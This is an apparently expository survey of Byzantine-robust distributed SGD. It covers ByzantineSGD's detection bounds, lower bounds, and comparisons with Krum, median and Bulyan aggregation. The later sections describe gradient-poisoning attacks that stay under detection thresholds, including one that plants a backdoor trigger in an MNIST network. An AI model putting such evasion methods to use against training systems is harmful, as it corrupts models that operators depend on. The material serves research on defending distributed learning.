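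For an honest worker, X_t is the error g_{t,i} − ∇f(x_t). Let B* be the sum of the true gradients at the points visited. The server does not know B*. Alistarh and colleagues apply the inequality to every honest worker in every round, allowing a failure probability of δ/(8mT) each time, and conclude that B_i stays within 2V√(T·C) of B* throughout. The B_i values of any two honest workers are then at most 4V√(T·C) apart, which is the limit in the table. The argument for A_i is the same, except that each term can err by as much as DV, because x_t − x_1 has length at most D.

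### A worked example

With m = 10 workers, T = 10,000 rounds and a failure probability of δ = 0.01, 16mT/δ is 160 million, C is about 18.9, and the limit for B is 4V·√(10,000 × 18.9), or about 1,740V. Suppose one worker adds an error of 0.3V in the same direction every round.

| Round | Honest drift, at most about √t·V | Drift of the biased worker, 0.3t·V | Limit for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10V | 30V | 1,740V |
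| 1,000 | 32V | 300V | 1,740V |
| 5,800 | 76V | 1,740V | 1,740V |
| 10,000 | 100V | 3,000V | 1,740V |

Ignoring the error of the median, the biased worker crosses the limit after roughly 5,800 rounds. The 4V check would never find it, because its error in any single round is well inside the honest noise. Its drift exceeds the typical honest drift almost from the start, but the limit is much higher because it must hold for every honest worker in every round with 99% certainty, and because Alistarh and colleagues chose generous constants.

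A limit that grows with the round number would detect the biased worker sooner. The proof shows that honest workers' totals at round t are within 4V√(t·C) of each other. The paper's informal description uses a limit of this kind, but the formal algorithm fixes it at its final value. The biased worker would cross the growing limit after about 3,400 rounds.

A worker whose steady bias is below about 0.17V per round goes undetected for the whole run. In longer runs, the bias must be smaller to go undetected. Over a million rounds, the limit on total error is about 19,400V, or about 0.02V per round. Behaving honestly at first does not let a worker add more total error. A worker that is honest for 5,000 rounds and then adds 0.3V per round finishes the run undetected, but it contributes a total error of only about 1,500V, less than a worker that stays just under the limit from the beginning.

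### Why the surviving bad workers do little harm

The usual analysis of SGD follows the squared distance from the model to x*. If ξ_t is the server's combined gradient, one step gives

‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_t − x*‖² − 2η⟨ξ_t, x_t − x*⟩ + η²‖ξ_t‖².

Convexity relates the middle term to the objective, because ⟨∇f(x_t), x_t − x*⟩ ≥ f(x_t) − f(x*). If ξ_t were the true gradient and the steps were small, the model would move closer to x* in every round where f(x_t) is well above f(x*). The squared distance to x* starts at no more than D² and cannot fall below zero, so the number of such rounds would be limited.

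In reality ξ_t contains errors, and they enter the analysis in two places. The variance term is the average over the rounds of

‖(1/m)·Σ_i (g_{t,i} − ∇f(x_t))‖²,

where the sum covers the workers still taking part. The 4V check controls it without any memory. The median gradient of a round lies within 3V of the true one, so a vector that passes the check is at most 7V off, and all the bad workers together shift the average by at most 7αV. The honest errors partly cancel and add an amount of order V√(C/m). The variance term is multiplied by η, so smaller steps also reduce its effect.

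Smaller steps do not help with the bias term,

Σ_t Σ_i ⟨g_{t,i} − ∇f(x_t), x_t − x*⟩.

It measures how far the errors, added up over the run, have pushed the model away from x*. Ideally the server would track this sum for each worker, but it knows neither the true gradient nor x*. Alistarh and colleagues get around the second problem by going through the starting point and writing x_t − x* = (x_t − x_1) + (x_1 − x*). The contribution of worker i then becomes

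(A_i − A*) + ⟨B_i − B*, x_1 − x*⟩,

where A* and B* are the totals of an imaginary worker that always sends the true gradient. The vector x_1 − x* is unknown but never changes, and its length is at most D. The second part is therefore at most D·‖B_i − B*‖, whatever x* is. The medians stand in for A* and B*.

Checking B alone can miss a bad worker. Suppose a model has one parameter whose best value is the starting point, and noise keeps moving the model back and forth between D/2 above that value and D/2 below it. A bad worker adds −0.5V to its gradient whenever the model is above and +0.5V whenever it is below. Since the server steps against the gradient, both errors push the model away from the best value. The errors cancel in B, so B does not reveal them. They accumulate in A because the displacement changes sign together with the error, and each round therefore subtracts 0.25DV from A.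 With the numbers of the worked example, A crosses its limit of about 1,740DV after roughly 7,000 rounds.

A alone would not be enough either. A steady error in a worker's gradients barely changes A if the model stays close to its starting point or moves at right angles to the error, but it still shows up in B.

If the server never catches a bad worker, that worker's A_i is within 4DV√(T·C) of the median, which is itself within 2DV√(T·C) of A*. Its B_i is within 4V√(T·C) of a median that is within 6V√(T·C) of B*. The worker therefore contributes at most (6 + 10)·DV√(T·C) to the bias term. This bound grows like √T, while the gaps in f add up over T rounds, so the average damage per round shrinks like 1/√T. The honest workers together contribute at most 4DV√(T·m·C), because their independent errors cancel across workers as well as across rounds. Because of these two bounds, the algorithm reaches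 the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors and lower-order terms.

### Why the server need not start again

Alistarh and colleagues prove that ByzantineSGD does not need to discard the model and start again after catching a bad worker. With b bad workers, it could otherwise restart b times, and the running time would grow accordingly.

The server runs its checks before it takes the step, so it never applies the gradient that puts a worker over a limit. It applied the worker's earlier gradients while the worker's totals were still within the limits. The bound of 16DV√(T·C) therefore covers both a worker that the server expels in round 6,000 and one that it never expels.

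The honest workers' records also remain valid even if a bad worker influenced which points the model visited, because their errors still have mean zero given the earlier rounds.

### A gap in the limit for B

The limit of 4V√(T·C) for B is too tight to protect every honest worker, because the server may pick a bad worker's total as the median. In the worked example, suppose four of the ten workers are bad and have steered their totals to 1,750V above B* in some coordinate. Suppose also that two honest totals are 50V above B* and another is 50V below it. Each bad total then has six workers within 1,740V, the four bad ones and the two honest ones above B*, so it qualifies as a vector median. If the server picks it, the honest worker below B* is 1,800V away and the server expels it.

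In the worst case, a median can be 6V√(T·C) from B* and an honest worker's total 2V√(T·C) from B* on the opposite side, so the server should expel only workers whose totals are more than 8V√(T·C) from the median. The check on single gradients already allows for this, since it selects the median with a radius of 2V and expels workers at 4V. The scalar median of the A_i needs no correction, because with an honest majority it always lies between two honest values. SafeguardSGD, a later algorithm by Allen-Zhu and colleagues for non-convex problems, chooses the median at one threshold and expels workers at twice that threshold.

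The wider limit changes the constants in the guarantee but not the way the error depends on T, m or α. In the example, the limit would be about 3,480V, and the worker with a bias of 0.3V would not be caught during the run. A sharper use of Pinelis's theorem allows a lower limit. The theorem bounds the largest length that the sum ever reaches, so the proof does not need to allow for a separate failure in each of the T rounds. Honest workers' totals then stay within V√(2T·log(8m/δ)) of B*, or about 424V. Four times this distance, about 1,700V, is a safe limit for expulsion and is slightly below the original limit.

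### Strongly convex objectives

If f is strongly convex with constant μ, the server can run ByzantineSGD several times in a row, each time in a ball half as wide. Strong convexity guarantees that

(μ/2)·‖x − x*‖² ≤ f(x) − f(x*),

so a point with a low objective value must be close to x*. Suppose that the server knows a starting point within D of x*. It runs the algorithm until the gap in f is at most μ(D/2)²/2, which places the new point within D/2 of x*. From there it starts a new epoch with D/2 in place of D, then one with D/4, and so on.

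Reaching accuracy ε takes log₂√(μD²/(2ε)) epochs, rounded up, which is seven when μ = 1, D = 10 and ε = 0.01. When noise is the main obstacle, halving the radius quadruples the number of rounds an epoch needs, so the last epoch takes about three quarters of the total. Alistarh and colleagues note that a more elaborate analysis of a single run could also work, but they chose repeated epochs because the proof is simpler.

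Each epoch resets the totals and starts with all m workers, including those the server expelled earlier. An expelled bad worker can therefore do harm again, but only a bounded amount. The proof for each epoch uses only that epoch's gradients, so the set of bad workers could in principle change between epochs, though not within one.

### What the guarantee assumes

**ByzantineSGD assumes that the noise never exceeds V.** Alistarh and colleagues call this assumption standard in parts of the literature, since it holds whenever the loss on each sample changes at a limited rate. Karimireddy and colleagues object that it is unlikely to hold in practice. They are criticizing SafeguardSGD, but the objection applies equally to ByzantineSGD. The analysis is easy to extend to Gaussian noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues state that their results for SafeguardSGD still hold, up to logarithmic factors, if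 large errors are only as rare as in a Gaussian distribution, and both papers use Pinelis's inequality as their main tool.

Rare but very large errors are a more serious problem because the limits scale with the worst error, not the typical one. Suppose an honest gradient is usually off by 1 but off by 100 once in 10,000 samples. The error's standard deviation is about 1.4, but V must be 100. Over 10,000 rounds, the limit for B is then about 174,000, so a bad worker can add an error of 17, twelve times the standard deviation, in every round without crossing it. Alistarh and colleagues left open whether weaker assumptions would allow similar results or make the problem provably harder.

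The proof assumes that **every honest worker draws from the same data distribution**, so that each honest gradient equals ∇f(x_t) on average. If one honest hospital's patients differ from the others' and this shifts its gradients by a constant 0.3V, its total drifts exactly as the biased worker's does in the example, and the server expels it after about 5,800 rounds.

**Fixed identities.** ByzantineSGD uses the most history of the methods compared in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024), since it relies on all T rounds. Dorfman and colleagues point out that a worker that recovers from a fault may still be penalised for its past behaviour. In the example, a machine that is off by 3V for 600 rounds because of a hardware problem, then works perfectly, accumulates a drift of 1,800V. The server expels it and loses its good gradients for the rest of the run. Dorfman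 and colleagues expect workers' behaviour to change like this in volunteer computing, where machines fail regularly, and in federated learning, where devices come and go and a software update can open or close a security hole.

An attacker might also rejoin under a new name to escape its record. To prevent this, Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the operator register all participants in advance.

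The server must know V, D and T to set its limits. Overestimating V by a factor of two lets every bad worker deviate twice as far without being expelled, while badly underestimating it causes the server to expel honest workers.

**A trusted server.** Alistarh and colleagues write that standard techniques can remove the trusted central server if the workers communicate over authenticated channels, but they also list a version without one among the open problems.

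The paper by Alistarh and colleagues contains no experiments, and its conclusion leaves a practical evaluation to future work. Two of the three NIPS reviewers complained about this, though one of them also praised the proofs as elegant and easy to verify. The third attached great importance to the sample complexity, which does not grow with the number of parameters d.

ByzantineSGD depends on convexity. The proof uses it to turn the inner product with x_t − x* into a gap in f, and the total A is useful only because of that step. When the loss has many minima, a gradient need not point away from any particular one, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues later found that a simple attack defeats ByzantineSGD on a neural network. The reviewer who praised the proofs also doubted that the method could be adapted to non-convex problems, but expected a different failure, in which groups of workers would end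 up near different minima with models that could not be combined. That worry seems misplaced, because the workers keep no models of their own and all compute their gradients at the same point x_t.

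## What ByzantineSGD costs, and the limit no method can beat

ByzantineSGD's running time follows from the limits it places on undetected workers. Each bad worker can add at most 16DV√(T·C) to the bias term. There are αm of them, and the server divides by m and averages over T rounds, so together they cost at most 16αDV√(C/T) in accuracy. The honest workers' noise costs 4DV√(C/(mT)). If the gradient of f changes by at most L times the distance moved, Alistarh and colleagues obtain

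f(x̄) − f(x*) = O(LD²/T + DV√(C/(mT)) + αDV√(C/T)),

where x̄ is the average of the points visited. Requiring this to be at most ε and solving for T gives

T = Õ(LD²/ε + V²D²/(mε²) + α²V²D²/ε²).

The tilde hides logarithmic factors. With L, D and V treated as constants, this is Õ(1/ε + 1/(ε²m) + α²/ε²), and each term pays for something different:

- **Optimisation, 1/ε.** Gradient descent would need these rounds even with exact gradients, so extra workers don't reduce them.
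- **Sampling, 1/(ε²m).** These rounds average out the honest noise, and the m workers share the job.
- **Byzantine workers, α²/ε².** The fraction α is squared because errors shrink only as 1/√T, so twice the damage takes four times as many rounds to average away.

Ordinary mini-batch SGD, in which the server averages one sample gradient from each worker, needs O(1/ε + 1/(ε²m)) rounds. ByzantineSGD therefore adds only some logarithmic factors and the α² term, which vanishes when α is zero.

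For strongly convex objectives, the number of rounds is Õ(1/μ + 1/(μεm) + α²/(με)), and the three terms have the same roles as before. Averaging out noise to reach ten times the accuracy now takes ten times as many rounds, instead of a hundred times as many. If f is convex but its gradient can change abruptly, the optimisation term rises to G²D²/ε², where G is the steepest slope of f. Extra workers then help much less, and the Byzantine term matters only if αV is larger than G.

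### An example with 100 workers

Suppose that ε = 0.01 and m = 100. With constants and logarithms dropped, the rounds for a convex problem are as follows.

| Setting | Optimisation | Sampling | Byzantine | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest machine alone | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,100 |
| 100 workers, α = 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 workers, α = 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 100 workers, α = 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 1,100 |

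Even with 30 bad workers, the group finishes in about a ninth of the rounds one honest machine would need, and the operator doesn't have to know which machines are honest. But the group computes more gradients in total, about 110,000 compared with 10,100 for the single machine.

The Byzantine term overtakes the sampling term at α = 1/√m, which corresponds to √m bad workers. This threshold fraction shrinks as the system grows, from 10% with 100 workers to 1% with 10,000.

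The two noise terms add up to (1/m + α²)/ε². In terms of noise, the team is worth 1/(1/m + α²) honest workers, which is 50 at α = 0.1 and 10 at α = 0.3. If 30% of workers are always bad, no team, however large, is worth more than about 11 honest workers. Alistarh and colleagues therefore claim a speed-up proportional to m only while m is below both 1/ε and 1/α². The Byzantine term matters less if the number of bad workers stays fixed as the team grows, because α then falls. With 10 bad workers among 1,000, the sampling term is 10 rounds and the Byzantine term is 1.

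The proven guarantee is far weaker than these figures suggest. With L = D = V = 1 and a failure probability of 0.01, the constants in the published theorem give about six million rounds at α = 0.1 and about half a million at α = 0. The ratio is about 12, compared with 1.5 in the table, because the proof bounds the bad workers' influence less tightly than the honest noise. Alistarh and colleagues did not try to make the constants small, and actual training may need far fewer rounds.

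### Two alternatives that use a median

A simpler defence is to make every honest gradient nearly exact. In each round, every worker averages about 1/ε² fresh samples, which brings its gradient within about ε of the true one. The server then steps along a vector median, which is within about 2ε of the true gradient. Gradient descent takes at least 1/ε rounds, so each worker uses about 1/ε³ samples. In the example this is a million samples per worker, compared with 300 for ByzantineSGD at α = 0.1. Adding workers doesn't reduce the number each one needs, because each must reach the required accuracy alone.

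Median-based gradient descent, the coordinate-wise method of Yin and colleagues, is much more economical because each worker reuses the same n samples in every round. With the dependence on d restored, the error is of order α/√n + √(d/(nm)) + 1/n, so accuracy ε requires about

n = α²/ε² + d/(ε²m) + 1/ε.

The Byzantine term is the same as for ByzantineSGD, and the extra factor d applies only to the sampling term. (The comparison by Alistarh and colleagues leaves out the 1/ε, which comes from skewed noise.)

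| Method for smooth convex f | Samples per worker | Gradient computations per worker | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch SGD, only if α = 0 | 1/ε + 1/(ε²m) | the same | the same |
| ByzantineSGD | 1/ε + 1/(ε²m) + α²/ε² | the same | the same |
| Median of near-exact gradients | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ | 1/ε |
| Median-based gradient descent | 1/ε + d/(ε²m) + α²/ε² | samples × 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Minimum for any method | 1/(ε²m) + α²/ε² | the same | no bound proved |

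The server does work of order md per round in both ByzantineSGD and median-based gradient descent. In the example, both methods need about 300 samples per worker when the model has one parameter and α = 0.1. ByzantineSGD computes 300 gradients per worker and communicates 300 times, while the median method computes 30,000 gradients per worker but communicates only 100 times.

The gap is smaller for strongly convex problems, where gradient descent needs only about 1/μ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. Chen and colleagues analyse the geometric median of means for these problems. It also makes few passes, but its Byzantine term is proportional to α instead of α².

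The factor d matters less than it appears to, because the median's guarantee holds only when m exceeds 4d times a logarithm. With α = 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, 100 workers meet this condition only for a model with a single parameter. Wherever the guarantee holds, d/m is below one quarter, so the sampling term never exceeds a quarter of what one machine alone would need.

The table also treats both noise levels as constants, so it doesn't show that the median analysis makes weaker noise assumptions, namely bounded variance and skewness. In the earlier example of an honest error that is usually 1 but occasionally 100, V² is about 5,000 times the variance, so ByzantineSGD's noise terms are about 5,000 times larger than they would be if they depended on the variance instead.

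### Why no method can avoid the α² term

Alistarh and colleagues prove the limit with a problem that has one parameter x, restricted to the interval from −D to D. The objective is one of two straight lines,

f₊(x) = εx/D or f₋(x) = −εx/D.

The function f₊ is minimized at −D, and f₋ at +D. The value f₊(x) is within ε of its minimum only if x is negative, and f₋(x) is within ε of its minimum only if x is positive. Any method that solves the problem to accuracy ε therefore also determines which line is the true one.

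An honest worker's gradient is Gaussian with mean ε/D or −ε/D and standard deviation V. Its distribution doesn't depend on x, so choosing the query points cleverly doesn't help. After T rounds, the server has at most T numbers from each worker. If all workers are honest, the server can find the sign of the slope by averaging the mT numbers once T is of order V²D²/(ε²m), which is the sampling term.

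Byzantine workers can hide the sign for longer. Let φ₊ and φ₋ be the probability densities of an honest worker's whole list in the two cases. If the true slope is positive, the bad workers draw their lists from a density Q₊ proportional to φ₋ − φ₊ wherever that difference is positive, and zero elsewhere. If the true slope is negative, they use Q₋, with the roles reversed. Yin and colleagues give this construction explicitly in their own lower bound. When the bad workers are just numerous enough to fill the gap between the densities,

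(1 − α)φ₊ + αQ₊ = (1 − α)·max(φ₊, φ₋) = (1 − α)φ₋ + αQ₋.

The server receives the same mixture of lists in both cases, so no computation can distinguish the cases. Adding workers only lets the server estimate that mixture more precisely, which is why m does not appear in the Byzantine term.

The bad workers can fill the gap as long as the area by which one density exceeds the other, known as the total variation distance, is at most α/(1 − α). If they have workers to spare, those can send the same thing in both cases. The centres of the two densities are 2ε√T/(VD) standard deviations apart, and for small separations the total variation distance is about 0.4 times that number. Hiding the slope therefore stops working only when ε√T/(VD) reaches the order of α, which means

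T of order α²V²D²/ε².

With V = D = 1, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the exact calculation gives about 195 rounds. In this problem the server can attain the limit simply by averaging each worker's list and taking the median of the averages. If 10% of a large team is bad, the bad workers can shift that median by at most 0.14 standard deviations of one worker's average, and this shift falls below the slope of 0.01 after the same 195 rounds. At α = 0.3 the limit is about 3,200 rounds, which is more than the 1,100 in the earlier example because that example dropped the constants.

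In this construction each worker is bad independently with probability α. Alistarh and colleagues instead fix the number of bad workers at αm and take the indistinguishability result from *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017).

The strongly convex proof replaces the lines with two parabolas of curvature μ whose minima are at ±√(2ε/μ). The same argument gives the bound α²V²/(με). Yin and colleagues independently proved essentially the same bound. Theirs appears to have an extra factor of d, which Alistarh and colleagues attribute to a noise model whose total variance grows with d. The factor disappears when the total variance is held fixed.

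### How far the lower bound reaches

The theorem covers every method that succeeds with probability at least two thirds, including methods that don't use gradients, because workers may process their T samples in any way. The proof uses a one-dimensional problem, so the limit doesn't depend on having many parameters.

Alistarh and colleagues state the result only for α below 0.1. A larger group of bad workers can't make the problem easier, because some of them could behave honestly. The bound for α just under 0.1 therefore also holds for every larger fraction, and it is at most 25 times lower than α²V²D²/ε². The mixture construction gives a stronger bound, which in the example is about 17,800 rounds at α = 0.45 and grows without limit as α approaches one half. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) uses the same kind of argument for estimating a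 Gaussian mean, with a separate analysis for fractions above 3/8.

The two theorems also differ slightly in their assumptions, because the lower bound uses Gaussian noise, which ByzantineSGD's assumption excludes. Alistarh and colleagues point out that all mT Gaussian errors are very likely to stay within about V√log(mT), so this difference changes the comparison by only a logarithmic factor.

### What "optimal up to logarithms" means

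The optimality claim covers the sampling and Byzantine terms. Under the stated assumptions, no method can improve how these terms depend on ε, m and α, except by logarithmic or constant factors.

It doesn't extend to the optimisation term. Alistarh and colleagues note that acceleration, a standard refinement of gradient descent, could reduce that term from 1/ε to 1/√ε, or from 1/μ to 1/√μ. In the example, the total at α = 0.1 would fall from 300 to 210. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents an accelerated Byzantine-robust method for strongly convex problems. The method's optimisation term, √(L/μ), matches the paper's lower bound, but its noise terms are larger than the lower bound by a factor of (L/μ)^{3/2}.

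The square on α depends on assuming bounded noise. Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate this with a case where every honest vector has length at most ρ. The server can shorten any longer vector to length ρ and then average them all. A fraction α of bad vectors then moves the average by at most about αρ, so the squared error is at most about α²ρ². If only the variance is bounded, by ρ², the best possible squared error is of order αρ².

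The same thing happens over a whole training run. Suppose an honest gradient is almost always slightly negative, but about once in T/α samples it is so large and positive that it makes the true slope positive. Over T rounds, about a fraction α of the honest workers will draw such a sample. The server can't distinguish them from Byzantine workers that fake one, so it can't determine the sign of the slope. With the variance limited to σ², this ambiguity lasts until T is of order ασ²D²/ε². At α = 0.1 in the example, the Byzantine term would be of order 1,000 rounds instead of 100.

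Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound without the square, of order κσ²/ε², where ε is the target gradient norm and κ is the robustness coefficient of the aggregation rule. This bound is consistent with the 2018 result because Shi and colleagues consider the worst rule with a given coefficient and assume only bounded variance, while Alistarh and colleagues allow the best possible rule and assume bounded noise.

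Choosing an aggregation rule by its coefficient can therefore lose accuracy when the noise is bounded. Dorfman and colleagues point out that κ is at best of order α, which gives an error of order √(α/T), while the optimum under bounded noise is α/√T. At α = 0.01 the difference is a factor of ten. They use a "median-filtered mean" to reach the optimum. It finds a vector median, as ByzantineSGD does, and averages the vectors within a set distance of it. When each worker averages N samples, the squared error is of order (V²/N)·(α² + 1/m), up to logarithms. This rule does not satisfy the usual definition of a robustness coefficient, and the server must know V to set the distance.

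## Attacks hidden in gradient noise, and why memory is needed

ByzantineSGD evaluates each worker using everything that worker has sent since training began, while Krum and the median rules use only the current round. In 2019, two groups of researchers defeated these memoryless rules with vectors that look ordinary in any single round.

### Small shifts in many coordinates

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits the disagreement among honest workers. If the honest values for one coordinate have standard deviation s, many of them lie more than 0.5s or even 1s from their mean. Bad workers can therefore all shift their values by this much in the same direction and still sit among the honest ones. A trimmed mean keeps some of the bad values, and the median moves towards them.

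Krum compares whole vectors, which helps the bad workers in high dimensions. If each of the d coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation s, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2ds². A noiseless vector that differs from the true gradient by s in every coordinate is also about 2ds² from each honest vector, and one with a smaller shift is closer. Colluding workers can also send vectors close to one another, which lowers their Krum scores further.

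The attackers do not need to see the honest gradients. The defences assume that all workers draw from the same distribution, so a group of bad workers can estimate the honest mean and spread from its own data.

Baruch and colleagues trained two networks with 51 workers, of which up to 12 were bad, the most that Bulyan tolerates. One network had about 80,000 parameters and classified MNIST digits. The other had about a million and classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They first shifted every worker's vector and used plain averaging to find out how large a shift does damage.

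| Shift, in standard deviations | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

The attack does more damage on CIFAR-10 because the task is harder. Gradients vary more between workers, so a shift of one standard deviation is a larger error. In the main CIFAR-10 test, only a fifth of the workers were bad, and they shifted their gradients by one standard deviation.

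| Aggregation | Share of accuracy lost | Accuracy left, about |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Plain averaging did best because the honest workers dilute the shift. On MNIST, where 12 workers shifted their vectors by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moved by 0.36 standard deviations. Krum passes on one worker's vector undiluted, and it lost a third of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5% bad workers. Bulyan discards so many honest vectors in its first stage that the bad ones can make up almost half of what remains. Plain averaging is still unsafe, because one bad worker can take full control of the average by sending a large vector.

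Smaller shifts can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that the attacker chooses. With 12 bad workers and shifts limited to 0.2 standard deviations, the MNIST network learned to classify images with a bright square in one corner as zeros. Under Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, it did so at least 99.9% of the time, while its accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point. An operator who monitors only accuracy would probably miss the backdoor. Under averaging, the trigger worked 37% of the time in this test and every time in another test with larger shifts.

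One NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) asked whether it was a tautology that defences fail outside their own assumptions. The objection is fair as far as the theorems go. With 51 workers and 12 bad ones, Krum's guarantee requires the true gradient to be about 23 times as long as one worker's typical error. A shift the size of that error would then turn the step by only two or three degrees. But the gradient shrinks during training, so a long run eventually leaves the region that the guarantee covers. *A Little Is Enough* states in the abstract of its conference version that the attack depends on a high enough variance between the workers' gradients.

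### A close aggregate can point the wrong way

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, looked at the direction of the server's step. If A is the output of the aggregation rule, a small step against A lowers f only if A has a positive inner product with the true gradient. They therefore require at least

⟨∇f(x), E[A]⟩ ≥ 0.

Blanchard and colleagues had included a stricter version of this in their definition of resilience. Many other guarantees only limit the distance between A and the true gradient to some r, which gives

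⟨∇f(x), A⟩ ≥ ‖∇f(x)‖ · (‖∇f(x)‖ − r).

The right-hand side is positive only while the gradient is longer than r. With r = 0.5 and a gradient of length 10, A points at most three degrees away from the gradient. Once the gradient shrinks to length 0.3, A could have length 0.2 and point in the opposite direction without violating the distance bound.

The coordinate-wise median fails in this way when nearly half of the workers are bad. With 25 workers, the median is the 13th smallest value. If 12 bad values lie below the honest ones, the median is the lowest honest value, which may be negative even when the honest mean is positive. In an example by Xie and colleagues, the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, two bad values lie below them, and the median is −0.1.

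They prove that bad workers can reverse the median's expected direction if every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than s/√(m − b − 1), where s is the noise in the least noisy coordinate. This limit is 0.29s for 25 workers with 12 bad. With Gaussian noise, the median can fail even when the gradient is almost six times this limit, because the lowest of the 13 good workers' values is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean.

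Krum has the opposite weakness. It rejects distant vectors but may accept a short one that points backwards. In another example, six honest workers report 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.217, and three bad workers report −0.1. The bad value's score of 0.0244 is lower than the best honest score of 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1.

Xie and colleagues tested the median and Krum on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, each using 50 images per round, and averaged the results of ten runs. The attack began after some normal training, with 12 bad workers against the median and 11 against Krum, the largest numbers these rules allow. The median failed against vectors pointing opposite to the honest average. It also stopped making progress when the bad workers sent zeros, because with 12 zeros among 25 values the median is zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. Krum failed against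 opposite vectors up to the length of the honest average, but it withstood opposite vectors ten times as long.

These results explain why the rules had passed earlier tests. In Blanchard and colleagues' experiments, the attackers sent very long reversed gradients, which Krum rejects easily. Yin and colleagues used false labels, which probably put bad values on both sides of the honest ones, so that they partly cancelled. However, an attacker who controls 44% or 48% of the workers and sees every honest gradient is much stronger than the one Baruch and colleagues considered.

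Some recent convergence proofs still assume the inner-product condition. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) assumes Blanchard and colleagues' version of it in every round, and names Krum and the coordinate-wise median among the rules that satisfy it. The proof it cites for Krum does not cover points near a minimum, where the assumption may fail.

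### How a small bias adds up, and how a record exposes it

Suppose f(x) = ½μx² and the bad workers add a constant error δ to the aggregate. The server then uses μx + δ as its gradient, which is zero at x = −δ/μ rather than at the minimum. Training settles around that point, where f is δ²/(2μ) too high. Reducing the step size shrinks the random noise around the point but doesn't move the point. If μ is small, the objective is nearly flat, and the model drifts far from the minimum before the slope balances the error.

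Suppose a biased worker's value in one coordinate follows the honest distribution shifted by 0.3 standard deviations. An observer who knows both distributions, and sees a single value from a worker that is equally likely to be honest or biased, can guess correctly only 56% of the time. Averaging the worker's values over 100 rounds reduces the standard error to 0.1 standard deviations, so the shift equals three standard errors and the observer is right 93% of the time. With 400 rounds, this rises to 99.9%. Allen-Zhu and colleagues used a shift of this size in their experiments, and SafeguardSGD, which keeps records of each worker across rounds, caught the workers responsible.

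A server can also learn more from a single round by comparing many coordinates at once. The bad workers' shifts line up while honest noise points in all directions, so the server can look for a direction in which the vectors are unusually spread out. Some robust estimators of the mean work this way. Karimireddy and colleagues object that these estimators need too much computation, which grows as d² per round. They also proved that no comparison within rounds can remove the error completely.

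### The limit on methods that ignore identities

The gradients the server receives can be arranged in a table with one row for each round and one column for each worker. Karimireddy and colleagues call a method permutation-invariant if shuffling the entries within each row does not change its output, even when each row is shuffled differently. Such a method can use what the workers sent in each round, but cannot link a worker's gradient in one round to its gradient in another.

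Their theorem says that for every permutation-invariant method there is a strongly convex problem, with constant μ and honest noise of variance at most σ², on which the expected gap in f after T rounds is at least of order

ασ²/μ.

The number of rounds does not appear in this bound. The proof uses two situations that produce the same messages. Here they are for 1,000 workers with μ = σ = 1 and α = 0.06:

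| | All workers honest | 60 workers Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | ½x² − 0.1x | ½x² |
| Best x | 0.1 | 0 |
| Honest gradient | x − 10 with probability 1%, otherwise x | always x |
| Byzantine workers | none | about ten send x − 10 in each round, the others send x |

In both situations the server receives about ten copies of x − 10 and 990 copies of x per round, and these counts vary randomly in the same way. A permutation-invariant method therefore cannot tell the two situations apart, so in at least one of them its answer is at least 0.05 away from the best x, and f is at least 0.00125 above its minimum. Running more rounds does not help, because the two situations continue to produce the same distribution of gradients.

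A server that records which worker sent each value can easily tell the situations apart. After 1,000 rounds, if all workers are honest, each has sent x − 10 about ten times. Otherwise, 60 workers have sent it about 167 times each, and the other 940 have never sent it.

The imitation fails if, in some round, more honest workers would have drawn the rare gradient than there are bad workers to fake it. The theorem therefore requires αm ≥ 4(1 + log T). With 60 bad workers, this covers runs of up to 1.2 million rounds. With ten, it covers only four rounds, so the theorem doesn't apply to long runs with the small teams used in most experiments. The accuracy losses in those experiments suggest that small teams are also vulnerable, but they don't prove that the same limit holds.

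The result holds even when the noise is bounded. No honest error in the example exceeds 10, so the example satisfies ByzantineSGD's assumption with V = 10. In terms of V, the limit on permutation-invariant methods is of order α²V²/μ. In strongly convex problems, the error that bad workers cause in ByzantineSGD is about this quantity divided by T, up to logarithmic factors.

### Which methods the limit covers

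The limit applies to Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median. It also applies to methods that remember their own past outputs but not the workers' individual gradients. For example, the server can apply momentum, a running average over past rounds, to the aggregation rule's outputs. Those outputs already contain the bad workers' bias, and averaging does not reduce a constant bias. Xu and colleagues use this design so that phones and other small devices need not store anything between rounds, and they report that its resilience is bounded by that of the aggregation rule. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes worker momentum, in which each worker averages its own gradients before the server aggregates them. The limit does not apply to this method because it keeps a separate history for each worker.

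ByzantineSGD and SafeguardSGD also escape this limit, as do some heuristic methods that give each worker a reputation score. Escaping the limit removes one obstacle to convergence but does not guarantee that a method converges.

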